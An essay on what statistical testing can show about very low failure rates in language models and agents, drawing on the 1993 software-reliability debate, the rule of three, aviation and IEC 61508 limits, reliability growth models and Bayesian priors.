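# What testing can show about very high reliability in language models

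## What a failure rate means for a language model

Reliability engineering is the study of how often systems fail and how to determine this. Its basic quantity is the failure rate, the probability that a system does the wrong thing on a given occasion or in a given hour of operation. Engineers set limits on this rate for aircraft controls, railway signals and reactor shutdown systems, some as low as one failure in a billion hours. In 1993, two papers argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software meets a limit that low.

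A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text or commands to other programs. A company can run many copies of one model in parallel, so testing is far quicker than it was for a flight computer in 1993. But a language model accepts almost any text, and some users look for inputs that make it fail. The failure rate someone can claim from a given testing budget depends first on what that rate measures.

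### Why a fixed program has a failure rate at all

Software doesn't wear out as hardware does. A program that gives the wrong answer to an input today would have given the same answer on the day it shipped. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli even called software reliability meaningless in this sense, because a program either matches its specification or doesn't. Wrong outputs still appear at random times because nobody can predict in detail which inputs the program will receive, and some of them trigger a flaw.

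Language models usually have a further source of randomness. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software that runs it draws one fragment accordingly. The same prompt can therefore get a good answer in the morning and a bad one in the afternoon. The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that this one fixed prompt produces the unwanted behaviour when the software samples the output. If P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, and q(x) is its elicitation probability, then

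failure rate = sum over all inputs x of P(x) · q(x)

For a conventional program without internal randomness, q(x) is 0 or 1, but for a language model it can be anything in between. A model that always fails on one prompt in 10,000 has the same failure rate as a model that fails on every prompt once in 10,000 tries. If a user hits a bad prompt on the first model, every retry fails, while on the second model a single retry almost always works. A tester who draws fresh prompts at random and runs each one once cannot tell the two models apart.

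### What has to be fixed before the number means anything

Suppose an online shop uses a model to handle refund requests, and the model can issue payments through a tool, an outside program it can operate. The shop requires that no customer ever gets back more than they paid. A failure is an output or action that breaks a stated requirement like this one, as judged by a stated scoring rule. The scorer is the person, program or model that applies the rule. Here, a short program that compares the refund with the amount paid would be enough. A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly, such as a response, a tool call or a whole task. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in use. The failure rate is the probability of failure per demand, for demands drawn from that profile.

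The failure rate changes when the profile changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the model overpays on 1 in a million ordinary requests, but on 1 in 1,000 requests that involve a partial refund in a foreign currency. If these refunds are 1% of the traffic, the overall rate is about 11 in a million. If their share rises to 10% during a holiday season, the overall rate rises to about 101 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that the reliability of operating systems differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no method for testing a program in one environment and predicting how reliable it would be in another.

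Even a tiny difference between past and future inputs can cause failures that the operating records don't show. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, described industrial software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating records a vendor gives a customer will usually contain no use of that mode. If the customer's plant occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though its past and future inputs agree in every other respect. Ladkin concluded that the past and future input distributions have to be identical, not just similar.

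The measured failure rate also depends on the requirement and the scorer. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) gave the example of a chemical reactor with a faulty temperature sensor. The sensor reports a spike that never happened, and the emergency cooling does not start. Nothing dangerous follows, because the reactor was never hot. This counts as a failure if the requirement is that cooling starts whenever the sensor reports a spike, but not if only dangerous failures count. The definitions in the main international standard on such systems support both readings. A scorer that misses half of the failures also halves the measured rate, which is why Ladkin lists perfect failure detection among the conditions for using the statistics.

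### When nobody has written down what failure is

Traditional safety functions come with a specification that an outsider could check. For example, the International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of its own standard (IEC, 2022) describes a valve that should open in 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar. Specifications for traditional systems can still be wrong. The same overview cites a study of 34 incidents with industrial control systems, which found that a bad specification was the primary cause of 44% of them.

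Many tasks given to language models, such as "summarise this contract" or "help this customer", have no written definition of failure. The essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* rejects most claims that a model is safe for this reason. It compares language models with a metal rod, which is rated for a certain load at a certain temperature for a certain time, and which passes or fails. The essay argues that nobody has anything like a specification of what a language model must and must not do, so there is nothing to verify the model against.

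Readers of the essay reasonably objected that a rod that meets a standard would be just as strong if no one had written the standard. They also pointed out that people recognise some kinds of harm when they see them, and that trying hard to provoke a harm and failing is some evidence that it is rare. In response, the author narrowed the claim to say that nobody can call a system safe in a specific way without being able to say what being unsafe in that way would look like.

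We need only the narrower version to define a failure rate, and it seems right. A vague wish can become a scoring rule if someone writes down criteria and appoints a scorer. The failure rate is then how often outputs break that rule. Whether the rule captures what people cared about is a separate question. The claim "harmless in 99.999% of conversations" is incomplete without the rule and the profile. A tester could check a claim such as "pays out too much in fewer than 1 in 100,000 refund requests, on last year's traffic".

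### From tool calls to tasks to hours

Suppose each demand fails with probability p, independently of the others. All N demands succeed with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each tool call independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, a task of 200 calls has about a 2% chance (1 − 0.9999^200) of containing at least one failed call. For a task of 2,000 calls, the chance is about 18%. A developer who wants only 1 in 10,000 tasks to contain a failed call, at 200 calls per task, needs a failure rate of about 1 in 2 million per call.

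This calculation assumes that calls fail independently. If failures cluster instead, so that a model that misreads its instructions gets all 200 calls in a task wrong, the same failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per call affects only 1 task in 10,000. The true failure rate per task can be anywhere from 0.01% to 2%, so assuming independence gives a figure close to the worst case. A failed call also doesn't necessarily ruin the task, since the model may detect and correct the error. Whether such a task counts as a failure again depends on the stated requirement.

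Converting a failure rate per demand into a rate per hour requires the number of demands per hour. Butler and Finelli did this calculation for a flight control system that reads 10 inputs per second and may fail with probability 10^-9 over a 10-hour mission. The mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the permitted failure rate per input is 2.78 × 10^-15. For a system with one input per minute and a limit of 10^-9 per hour, the permitted rate is much higher, about 1.67 × 10^-11 per input. The same rate would apply to each tool call by an AI agent that makes one call a minute under the same hourly limit.

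The whole conversation or task seems the best unit of demand for a language model. The statistics require, as Ladkin stressed, that earlier demands not affect later ones. A model without stored memory begins every conversation from the same state, but within a conversation each message becomes part of the input to the next reply. The drawback of using whole tasks is that hardly any two are the same. Ladkin met this problem with operating systems, where one demand is everything that happens between start-up and shutdown, and he thought it close to infeasible to show that past inputs match future ones. That requirement seems a little too strict, since sampling theory requires only that the tested tasks be random draws from the same profile as future ones, not that old tasks recur. But this is still hard to show for a product whose users keep inventing new uses.

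### What critical industries require

The best-known limit comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure condition may occur at most about once in 10^9 flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit follows from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each kill people, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or once in 10^9 hours.

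The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's current guidance, allows less severe failure conditions to occur more often. A minor condition, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, may occur roughly 10^-3 times per flight hour. The limit is 10^-5 for a major condition, which may involve injuries, and 10^-7 for a hazardous one, which may kill a small number of people. It is 10^-9 for a catastrophic condition, which involves multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft.

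When Littlewood and Strigini quoted the 10^-9 requirement in 1993, they added that it excluded software faults. The 2024 guidance makes a similar distinction. It calls mistakes in requirements, design or implementation "errors", which can cause failures but don't count as failures themselves. If a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the manufacturer may instead follow a disciplined development process, which is more rigorous when the possible outcome is worse. Aviation therefore exempted software from the 10^-9 requirement and never solved the problem of demonstrating that software met it. Almost every failure of a language model would be exempt too, because it would result from how people built and trained the model, not from a part wearing out.

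Outside aviation the main reference is IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems in chemical plants, machinery, railways and elsewhere. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Intertek (2026), a certification company, lists the target ranges for dangerous failures:

| Level | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High or continuous demand: failures per hour |
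|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

The two columns can be compared by accounting for how often a low-demand function has to act. In *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, Lundteigen and Rausand put the dividing line between low and high demand at once per year, and multiply the failure probability by the demand rate to get the frequency of hazardous events. With one demand a year and a failure probability of 10^-4, there are 10^-4 hazardous events a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about 10^-8 per hour, the upper edge of SIL 4 in the other column.

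Ladkin notes that the standard's numbers apply only to random failures of complete safety functions, including hardware, and that it classes software failures as systematic. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the standard recommends methods for developing the software but never requires anyone to demonstrate the software's reliability. They think such demonstrations should be routine, but they knew of very few.

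### The same rates at the scale of a language model

Suppose a service answers a billion requests a day and fails on 3 in a million of them. This failure rate per demand is better than SIL 4, the strictest low-demand range in the table, but it still means 3,000 failures a day. At this volume, the SIL 4 range would permit between 10,000 and 100,000 failures a day. Such a per-demand figure is excellent for a shutdown system that acts less than once a year, but a company can learn very little from it about a product in constant use.

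How serious 3,000 failures are depends on the requirement they break. Wrong payments, for example, do much more harm than clumsy summaries. Aviation rules require that the gravest outcomes not be expected to occur during the entire life of an aircraft type. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a rate of 10^-9 per hour gives about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A service with a billion requests a day would need a failure rate of about 3 in 10 trillion per request to have the same chance of a failure over a single year.

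### Being reliable and being shown to be reliable

A system can meet a limit like this without anyone knowing that it does. Littlewood and Strigini argued that a team following the best design practice might well achieve ultra-high reliability, which in the 1993 debate meant a failure rate below about one in ten million per hour, but would not know it until the product had run for a very long time. Their example of success was the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly stayed within 3 minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence came from years of operating many copies. For the same reason, under British guidance for nuclear plants, safety assessments could never assume a failure probability below 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical software, however good the software was.

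A test gives an upper bound on the failure rate, which is the largest rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence level. Suppose a tester runs a million independent requests drawn from the operational profile and sees no failures. If the true rate were 3 in a million, this would happen only about 5% of the time. The tester can therefore claim a rate of at most 3 in a million with 95% confidence, or at most 4.6 in a million with 99% confidence. More tests without a failure would lower the bound without changing the model. Demonstrating the rates that aviation requires would take so many tests that the testing time would be enormous, which is central to the 1993 argument.

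The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but a test with no failures can't show how far. A model that fails once in 10 million requests would pass the million-request test about 90% of the time, and its result would then be the same as that of a model that never fails. At a billion requests a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

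## The 1993 argument that testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

The 1993 argument turns on how many tests it takes to support a claim about a small failure rate. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each demand, and a tester runs n independent demands from the operational profile. All n succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the value of p at which a run without failures would have only a small probability a, such as 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set (1 − p)^n equal to a and solved for p:

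upper bound = 1 − a^(1/n)

The confidence level is 1 − a. For 95% confidence, a is 0.05, and its natural logarithm is about −3. The bound is therefore about 1 − e^(−3/n), which is very close to 3/n when n is large. This approximation is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication use the rule for samples of more than 30. At n = 30, the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

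Carter and Woolson used the exact formula to plan a small drug trial. Up to 31% of patients on one cancer drug lose some hearing, and researchers want to know whether an added treatment lowers that rate. If seven patients receive the treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate is below 31%. Six patients would be too few because the upper bound would be 32%.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours the rule of three for assigning a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale. If nobody saw a side effect among 3,000 trial patients, the rule gives it a frequency of 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate is one in a million. This figure is an upper bound at 95% confidence. The probability that the true rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends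 on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

An annex to IEC 61508, the safety standard with the four safety integrity levels (SILs), uses the same arithmetic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces its table. At 99% confidence, showing SIL 4 takes 460,000 demands without failure for a function that acts on demand, and 4.6 billion hours without failure for one that runs continuously. One copy would need about 525,000 years to run that long.

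### When the test finds a failure

A test with failures also gives an upper bound on p. After k failures, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability a. When n is large and p is small, the probability of k or fewer failures depends almost entirely on the expected number of failures, m = n·p. For one failure at 95% confidence, solving e^(−m)·(1 + m) = 0.05 gives m = 4.7, so the bound is 4.7/n. For two failures, the equation is e^(−m)·(1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05, and the bound is 6.3/n.

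The table applies this to a limit of one failure in a million demands. The last column shows how many times better than the limit a system must be to have a 90% chance of passing the test.

| Failures allowed | 95% upper bound | Tests needed | Times better than the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million | 28 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million | 9 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million | 6 |

A system that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests. A developer who allows no failures needs fewer test cases, but the model then needs a failure rate 28 times lower than the limit to be very likely to pass.

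The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose they plan 3 million tests, see one failure, and continue to 4.7 million to try to use the second row. A system exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%, so the tester can no longer claim 95% confidence.

### Life testing a flight computer

In life testing, engineers run a number of copies of a system under real operating conditions and record when each one fails, without looking at how the system works inside. Butler and Finelli applied this to a system that may fail with probability 10^-9 during a 10-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, this corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. With n copies running, and each failed copy replaced, the expected time until the r-th failure is

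expected time = (mean time to failure) · r / n

Testing one copy of a system until it failed would take 10^10 hours on average, or 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies at once would take 114,000 years to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli added that fault-tolerant flight systems were so expensive that a test could rarely include more than ten copies.

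Even 114 years is too short to distinguish a good system from a bad one. Suppose the bad system fails ten times as often as the good one. If the tester stops at the first failure and sets the pass mark so that a good system is rejected only 5% of the time, the bad system will pass more than half the time. Butler and Finelli calculated that the tester has to wait for three failures to reduce the bad system's chance of passing to about 1%, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. The rule of three gives the same figure, because 3 × 10^10 hours without failure, divided among 10,000 copies, is also 342 years.

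This part of the argument depends on how many copies someone can run at once. A million copies would accumulate 3 × 10^10 hours in about three and a half years. Testing that many flight computers was not feasible in 1993, but people now discuss running a million copies of a language model.

### Predicting reliability from a record of fixes

Reliability growth models, unlike life testing, use the faults that developers find and repair along the way. The developers run the program until it fails, fix the fault, run it again, and record how long each failure took to appear. They then fit a curve to this record and extend it to predict the failure rate of the latest version, which has had little testing. Littlewood and Strigini reported that no single model works for every program, but that engineers can compare several models on a program's past failures to learn which to trust. They thought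 the predictions were often accurate for modest reliability goals.

Butler and Finelli tried to reach ultra-high reliability this way. Their main example was program A1, one of six programs from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. Its failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.00077 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these rates, which implies that each fix divides the failure rate by about 4.1. The flight control system described earlier needs a rate of 2.78 × 10^-15 per input, which A1 would reach on the fitted line after 23 fixes. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs a second, that failure would take 3.4 × 10^5 years on average to occur.

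The other five programs would need between 9 and 58 fixes, and their last faults would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. The waits are this long because the last fault to be fixed before a program reaches the target causes failures almost as rarely as the target rate allows. One fix lowers A1's failure rate by a factor of 4.1, so its last fault can cause failures at most 4.1 times as often as the target rate. A single failure at the target rate takes 1.14 million years to appear, and for A1 a growth model can shorten that wait by a factor of 4.1 at most.

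The straight line also underestimates how many more fixes A1 would need. After the third fix, the program's failure rate was 0.0026, and the next three fixes together reduced it only by a factor of 3.4, or about 1.5 per fix. At that pace, A1 would need about 65 more fixes rather than 17.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same slowdown in the test records of a command and control system. The table shows part of their data. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the unit as seconds.

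| Failures so far | Total testing time (s) | Estimated mean time to next failure (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Testing time grew almost twelvefold between the first and last rows, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. If that trend continued, increasing the mean time to failure tenfold would take about 80 times as much testing. After more than 20 hours of running and 130 fixes, the program could still be expected to fail within about 18 minutes.

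Littlewood and Strigini explained this by differences in how often faults cause failures. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so developers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one of them improves reliability less. Littlewood illustrated this with data that E. N. Adams had published on nine large IBM products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. The figures for the first product imply that this third caused less than 1% of the failures, while the most active 0.7% of faults caused about 42%.

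A buyer can therefore infer little about the failure rate from the number of faults found and fixed. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, illustrates this with the same IBM data. Removing a hundred 5,000-year faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one five-year fault prevents 0.2. Zhao separates testing that looks for faults, which deliberately favours hard or suspicious inputs, from testing that supports a claim about future use. A developer who announces having fixed 500 problems in a model is describing the first kind. A growth model needs failure times from the second kind, because it predicts the failure rate only for the input distribution that produced its data.

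### Bad fixes and retrained models

Most growth models assume that every fix works, or they average over the ones that don't. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the fix can make the program. The failures recorded before the fix contain no information about that fault. They also cited evidence that some large systems reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

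Littlewood thought this was a more serious objection for nuclear safety systems than the diminishing returns, since their reliability targets are modest enough to test directly. He wrote that the cautious approach is to treat the program after each fix as a new program and count only the tests since then. Daniels and Tudor agree. Ten thousand hours without a failure are good evidence, but 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten fixes are not, even though no known faults remain in either case. The count restarts after any change unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data.

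For conventional software, an engineer can sometimes justify carrying over part of a clean test record by comparing the old code with the new and showing that a change affects only one function. This is much harder for a retrained language model. Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers from which it computes every output, so the elicitation probability of any prompt may shift a little, even if the prompt has nothing to do with the failure. There seems to be no good reason to carry over any of the record to a retrained model unless someone finds a way to bound these shifts.

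Suppose a developer tests a model on 3 million requests, finds one failure, retrains the model and tests it again. The second test needs 3 million fresh requests, because the developer has trained the model on the failure from the first set. Repeating this cycle also makes it more likely that some version passes by luck. A version whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tests ten such versions, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, and the developer will release that version.

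The developer can avoid most of this by leaving the model alone and adding a filter that refuses one type of request. If a refusal doesn't count as a failure under the stated requirement, the filter makes no input worse, so the old tests still give a valid bound of 4.7/n, the bound for one failure. The developer can't claim 3/n, the bound for no failures, because they designed the filter around the failure they saw. If refusals do count as failures, as they might for a shop's customers, the filter needs testing like any other change.

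### Butler and Finelli's exception

Butler and Finelli themselves described a type of system that escapes their argument. Let K be the number of inputs the system receives per hour, t the length of the mission in hours, P the permitted probability of failure during the mission, and R the time it takes to test one input. The permitted failure rate per input is about P/(K·t), so a tester has to wait for K·t/P inputs on average before seeing a failure at that rate. The expected test time is

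expected test time = R · K · t / P

A system that receives few inputs therefore needs less testing, as long as each test stays fast. Butler and Finelli calculated the time for P = 10^-9, a 10-hour mission and a tenth of a second per test:

| Inputs in operation | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
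| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

These are average waits for one failure. Supporting a claim with 95% confidence requires a failure-free test three times as long, or 48 days in the last row. Even so, they concluded that ultra-high reliability can be measured in a feasible time for a slow system that can be tested far faster than real time.

They did not expect this to help much in practice. The tester cannot choose K, because a flight control system has to read its sensors ten times a second or more. Slower systems usually do more work on each input, so R tends to grow as K shrinks, which makes the lower rows of the table too optimistic. Someone also has to decide whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Finally, their paper was about real-time systems, and a system that receives one input a month is not normally one.

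The exception also helps growth models, but only partly. If program A1 received one input a minute and the tester could run it 1,000 times faster, 17 fixes would be enough, and the last fault would take 42 years to appear. Running a thousand copies in parallel would cut this to about 15 days, but it would not remove the danger of a bad fix.

### How far a language model fits the exception

Parallel copies divide the test time by their number, which has the same effect as making R smaller. They don't change the number of tests. For a clean run at 95% confidence, this number is

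tests needed = 3 · (demands in the period) / (permitted probability of a failure in the period)

An agent that approves one large payment a day fits the exception well. If its chance of a wrong approval in a year must be at most one in a million, it needs to pass about 1.1 billion tests without an error. At 10 seconds per test, 10,000 copies running in parallel would finish in less than two weeks.

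Aviation sets its limit per flight hour of a single aircraft, and the nearest equivalent for a language model is an hour of work by a single agent. If an agent makes one tool call a minute, showing that it meets a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour takes 180 billion calls without a failure. At 10 seconds a call, that would take almost six years with 10,000 copies running, or three weeks with a million. The test is therefore no longer too slow to run, though it may be too expensive.

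A developer can't feasibly run enough tests for a popular service if the limit applies to the service as a whole. With a billion requests a day and at most a 1 in 10 chance of any failure in a year, the developer needs about 10 trillion tests without a failure, which is 28 times the service's traffic for the year. The factor of 28 is the same for every system under that limit, because the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of requests. Faster hardware doesn't help if people use it to serve more requests as well as to run more tests.

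All these figures assume independent tests, which a test campaign can easily violate. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 prompts from real traffic and runs each one 1,000 times. This gives a million runs but only 1,000 draws from the operational profile. A model that always fails on 1 in 1,000 of the prompts in real traffic would still pass every run 37% of the time. For failures that depend on the prompt, the bound is therefore 3 in 1,000 rather than 3 in a million. Zhao warns more generally that dependence can make 2,000 observations provide far less evidence than 2,000 independent trials.

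Software that stores state between runs raises a different problem. Daniels and Tudor object that running a million copies for an hour each is not equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, since the first test gives no confidence that the software will run for even two hours. They describe a program that works perfectly until a counter overflows on the 65,536th use. Testing a million fresh copies a few times each would never reveal the fault. They conclude that the statistics are unjustified for most software, because the probability of success changes from one run to the next. They accept that this probability might stay constant for a simple interlock without stored state.

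A language model that starts every conversation afresh seems closer to this interlock than most conventional programs are, and parallel testing suits it. An agent that keeps notes for weeks is much more like the program with the counter. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction, defining a language model's reliability over independent tasks and excluding workflows in which one task affects the next through memory or tools. For an agent that keeps notes, the demand would have to be the entire deployment, so a million ten-minute tests would give very little evidence of its reliability.

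Parallel tests can also mislead when every copy runs under the same conditions. Another program in Daniels and Tudor's paper mishandles 29 February, so if it started on 1 March 2016 it would run for 35,040 hours without failure and then break down. A million copies of an agent tested in the same week all run with the same date, websites and tool versions. Testers can vary these conditions in a simulation, but only the ones they think of.

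### Where measuring software reliability is practical

Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers had become too pessimistic. His main example was a control algorithm already in service. His team's test software ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. Showing a failure rate of at most 10^-6 per demand with 99% confidence takes 4.61 million tests without a failure, which a single core would finish in about four hours.

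Some programs are small enough to test on every possible input. If a program takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes/no flags, there are 134 million combinations, and Ashmore estimated that a 32-core machine could run them all within a day. He also suggested a partial version for monitoring software that must shut something down under certain conditions. If only a few million inputs require a shutdown, engineers can test all of those, but they then need a separate argument about unnecessary shutdowns.

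Ashmore wanted estimates of software failure rates because made-up ones lead to bad decisions. In his example, a software component and a mechanical part with a failure rate of 10^-2 back each other up, while a third part, with a failure rate of 10^-5, has no backup. Engineers often enter an absurdly low rate for the software, such as 10^-31, which makes the third part look like the main problem. If they can justify only 10^-2 for the software, the pair fails at a rate of about 10^-4, assuming the two fail independently. That is ten times the third part's rate, so engineers should improve the pair first. An estimate within a factor of ten is accurate enough to decide which to improve first.

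All of this is consistent with Butler and Finelli. Ashmore cited their paper and agreed that real-time software is a harder case, because a failure limit set per hour requires 4.61 million hours of testing instead of 4.61 million tests. He succeeded at around one failure in a million demands, for small programs with a precise specification. Littlewood described a similar success at a less strict level, a failure probability of 10^-4 per demand. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 46,000 demands without a failure, and engineers ran such a test on the main protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

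The counting argument applies to language models just as it does to Ashmore's algorithm, but most language models, unlike the algorithm, can't be tested exhaustively. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 text fragments, there are about 10^47 possible prompts of just ten fragments. Even running each prompt once wouldn't be exhaustive, since the model may answer differently the next time. A model whose only input is a form with a few fixed options could be tested almost exhaustively if its operator also turned off random sampling.

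Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, are much more pessimistic than Ashmore about plain random testing. They call it infeasible on a limited computing budget for language models that succeed 99.999% of the time, even though that failure rate, 10^-5, is ten times higher than the one Ashmore considered practical to show. They disagree partly because language models are expensive to run, and partly because Kim and colleagues want tight limits on both sides of the failure rate in order to compare models. Showing that the rate is below 10^-5 takes 300,000 tests without a failure, but measuring a rate of 10^-5 to within 10% takes about 38 million tests.

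### The argument after twenty years

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reaffirmed the main message of their 1993 paper that there were limits to what anyone could credibly claim about a system before it had been in use, and that some requirements far exceeded those limits. The requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B had needed a failure probability of 10^-7 per demand, while a newly proposed British reactor called for 10^-9.

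The 1993 paper showed how much failure-free operation each combination of claim and confidence requires, so that readers could judge whether they could afford it. Other writers often cited it for a fixed limit, such as 10^-4 or 10^-5 per demand, below which nobody could demonstrate a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini had never proposed such a limit, and they called it absurd to apply the same one to all systems. Their actual argument applies fully to language models, and only the number of tests people can afford has changed.

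Cheaper computing had changed that number by 2011. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers could now simulate very long tests, but pointed out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the scorer are completely trustworthy. These doubts are large for a language model. If the scorer catches only a share s of the failures, a clean run gives a bound of 3/(s·n). If it never recognises a certain type of failure, the bound doesn't cover that type, however large n is. A scorer that wrongly flags one correct call in a million would also raise 180,000 false alarms in a test of 180 billion tool calls, and someone would have to check each one before calling the run clean.

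## How far a clean test result should change belief

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a test without failures. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system often wants to know the probability that it will keep working instead.

Bayesian updating is the standard way to calculate this probability from the test result and earlier beliefs about the system. Before the test, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the prior. After the test, the assessor multiplies each one by the chance that a system with that failure rate would produce the observed result, then rescales them to add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are called the posterior.

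Suppose an assessor thinks a model fails on either 1 in 1,000 demands or 1 in 100,000, and considers the two equally likely. The model then passes all 2,000 demands in a test. A model with the higher failure rate would do this 13.5% of the time, and one with the lower rate 98% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.14. The odds on the higher rate therefore fall from 1 to 0.14, and its probability from 50% to 12%.

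### Predicting future demands from past ones

Littlewood and Strigini applied this to software that runs continuously and fails at an unknown rate per hour. They described the assessor's prior with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b. A prior with these values is worth roughly as much as having watched the system fail a times in b hours. After t0 hours of testing without a failure, the probability of no failure in the next t hours is

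((b + t0) / (b + t0 + t))^a

They also wanted a version for an assessor who knows nothing beforehand. Setting a and b close to zero seems natural, but after a test without failures this gives a posterior with infinite total probability, which is useless for prediction. They therefore gave every failure rate equal weight, which amounts to a = 1 and b = 0. The formula becomes

t0 / (t0 + t)

A system that has run for t0 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another t0 hours. An assessor would therefore need to watch a system run for a billion hours without failing before concluding that it has an even chance of surviving a billion more.

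Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this prior is unrealistic, so they also considered an assessor with genuine beliefs. In their example, the system needed an even chance of surviving a million hours and had passed a 1,000-hour test. An assessor with a = 0.11 and b = 837.2 would conclude after the test that the system had that chance. But this assessor would have given it a 46% chance before the test, so the test added only four percentage points. With larger values of a, the assessor would have to start even closer to 50% to reach the same conclusion.

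For a system that responds to demands, the simplest ignorance prior is uniform, with every failure rate p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance that the next m demands succeed after n successes is the average of (1 − p)^(n+m) divided by the average of (1 − p)^n. The average of (1 − p)^k over a uniform prior is 1/(k + 1), so the result is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After a million clean tests, the next million requests have a 50% chance of all being clean, and the next billion have about a 0.1% chance. A service that handles a billion requests a day would almost certainly fail at least once on its first day.

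Littlewood and Strigini used the same formula, with m = 1, to assess development methods. If a method has produced ten ultra-reliable products in ten attempts, the chance that it succeeds again is 11/12. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because it assumes the new project is similar to the old ones.

With a uniform prior, the rule of three can be read as a statement of belief that, after n clean tests, the failure rate has about a 95% chance of being below 3/n. But hardly anyone would hold this prior about a finished product. It gives a 50% chance that the product fails on more than half of all demands, and only a one in a million chance that its failure rate is below one in a million. An assessor might instead give equal probability to each factor-of-ten range between 1 and 10^-10. The table compares the two priors after a million clean tests.

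| Prior | Next million demands clean | Next billion demands clean |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 0.1% |
| Equal weight for each factor of ten | 92% | 21% |

With the same evidence, the second assessor is about 200 times more confident about the next billion demands. They considered failure rates around 10^-9 and below quite plausible from the start, and a million tests can't check whether the rate is that low.

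### Assuming the worst prior

Few people can justify a complete prior for a reliable system. Strigini and Povyakalo pointed out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013) that people who are good at judging probabilities, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, make predictions daily and soon learn whether they were right. An expert on critical software sees comparatively few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

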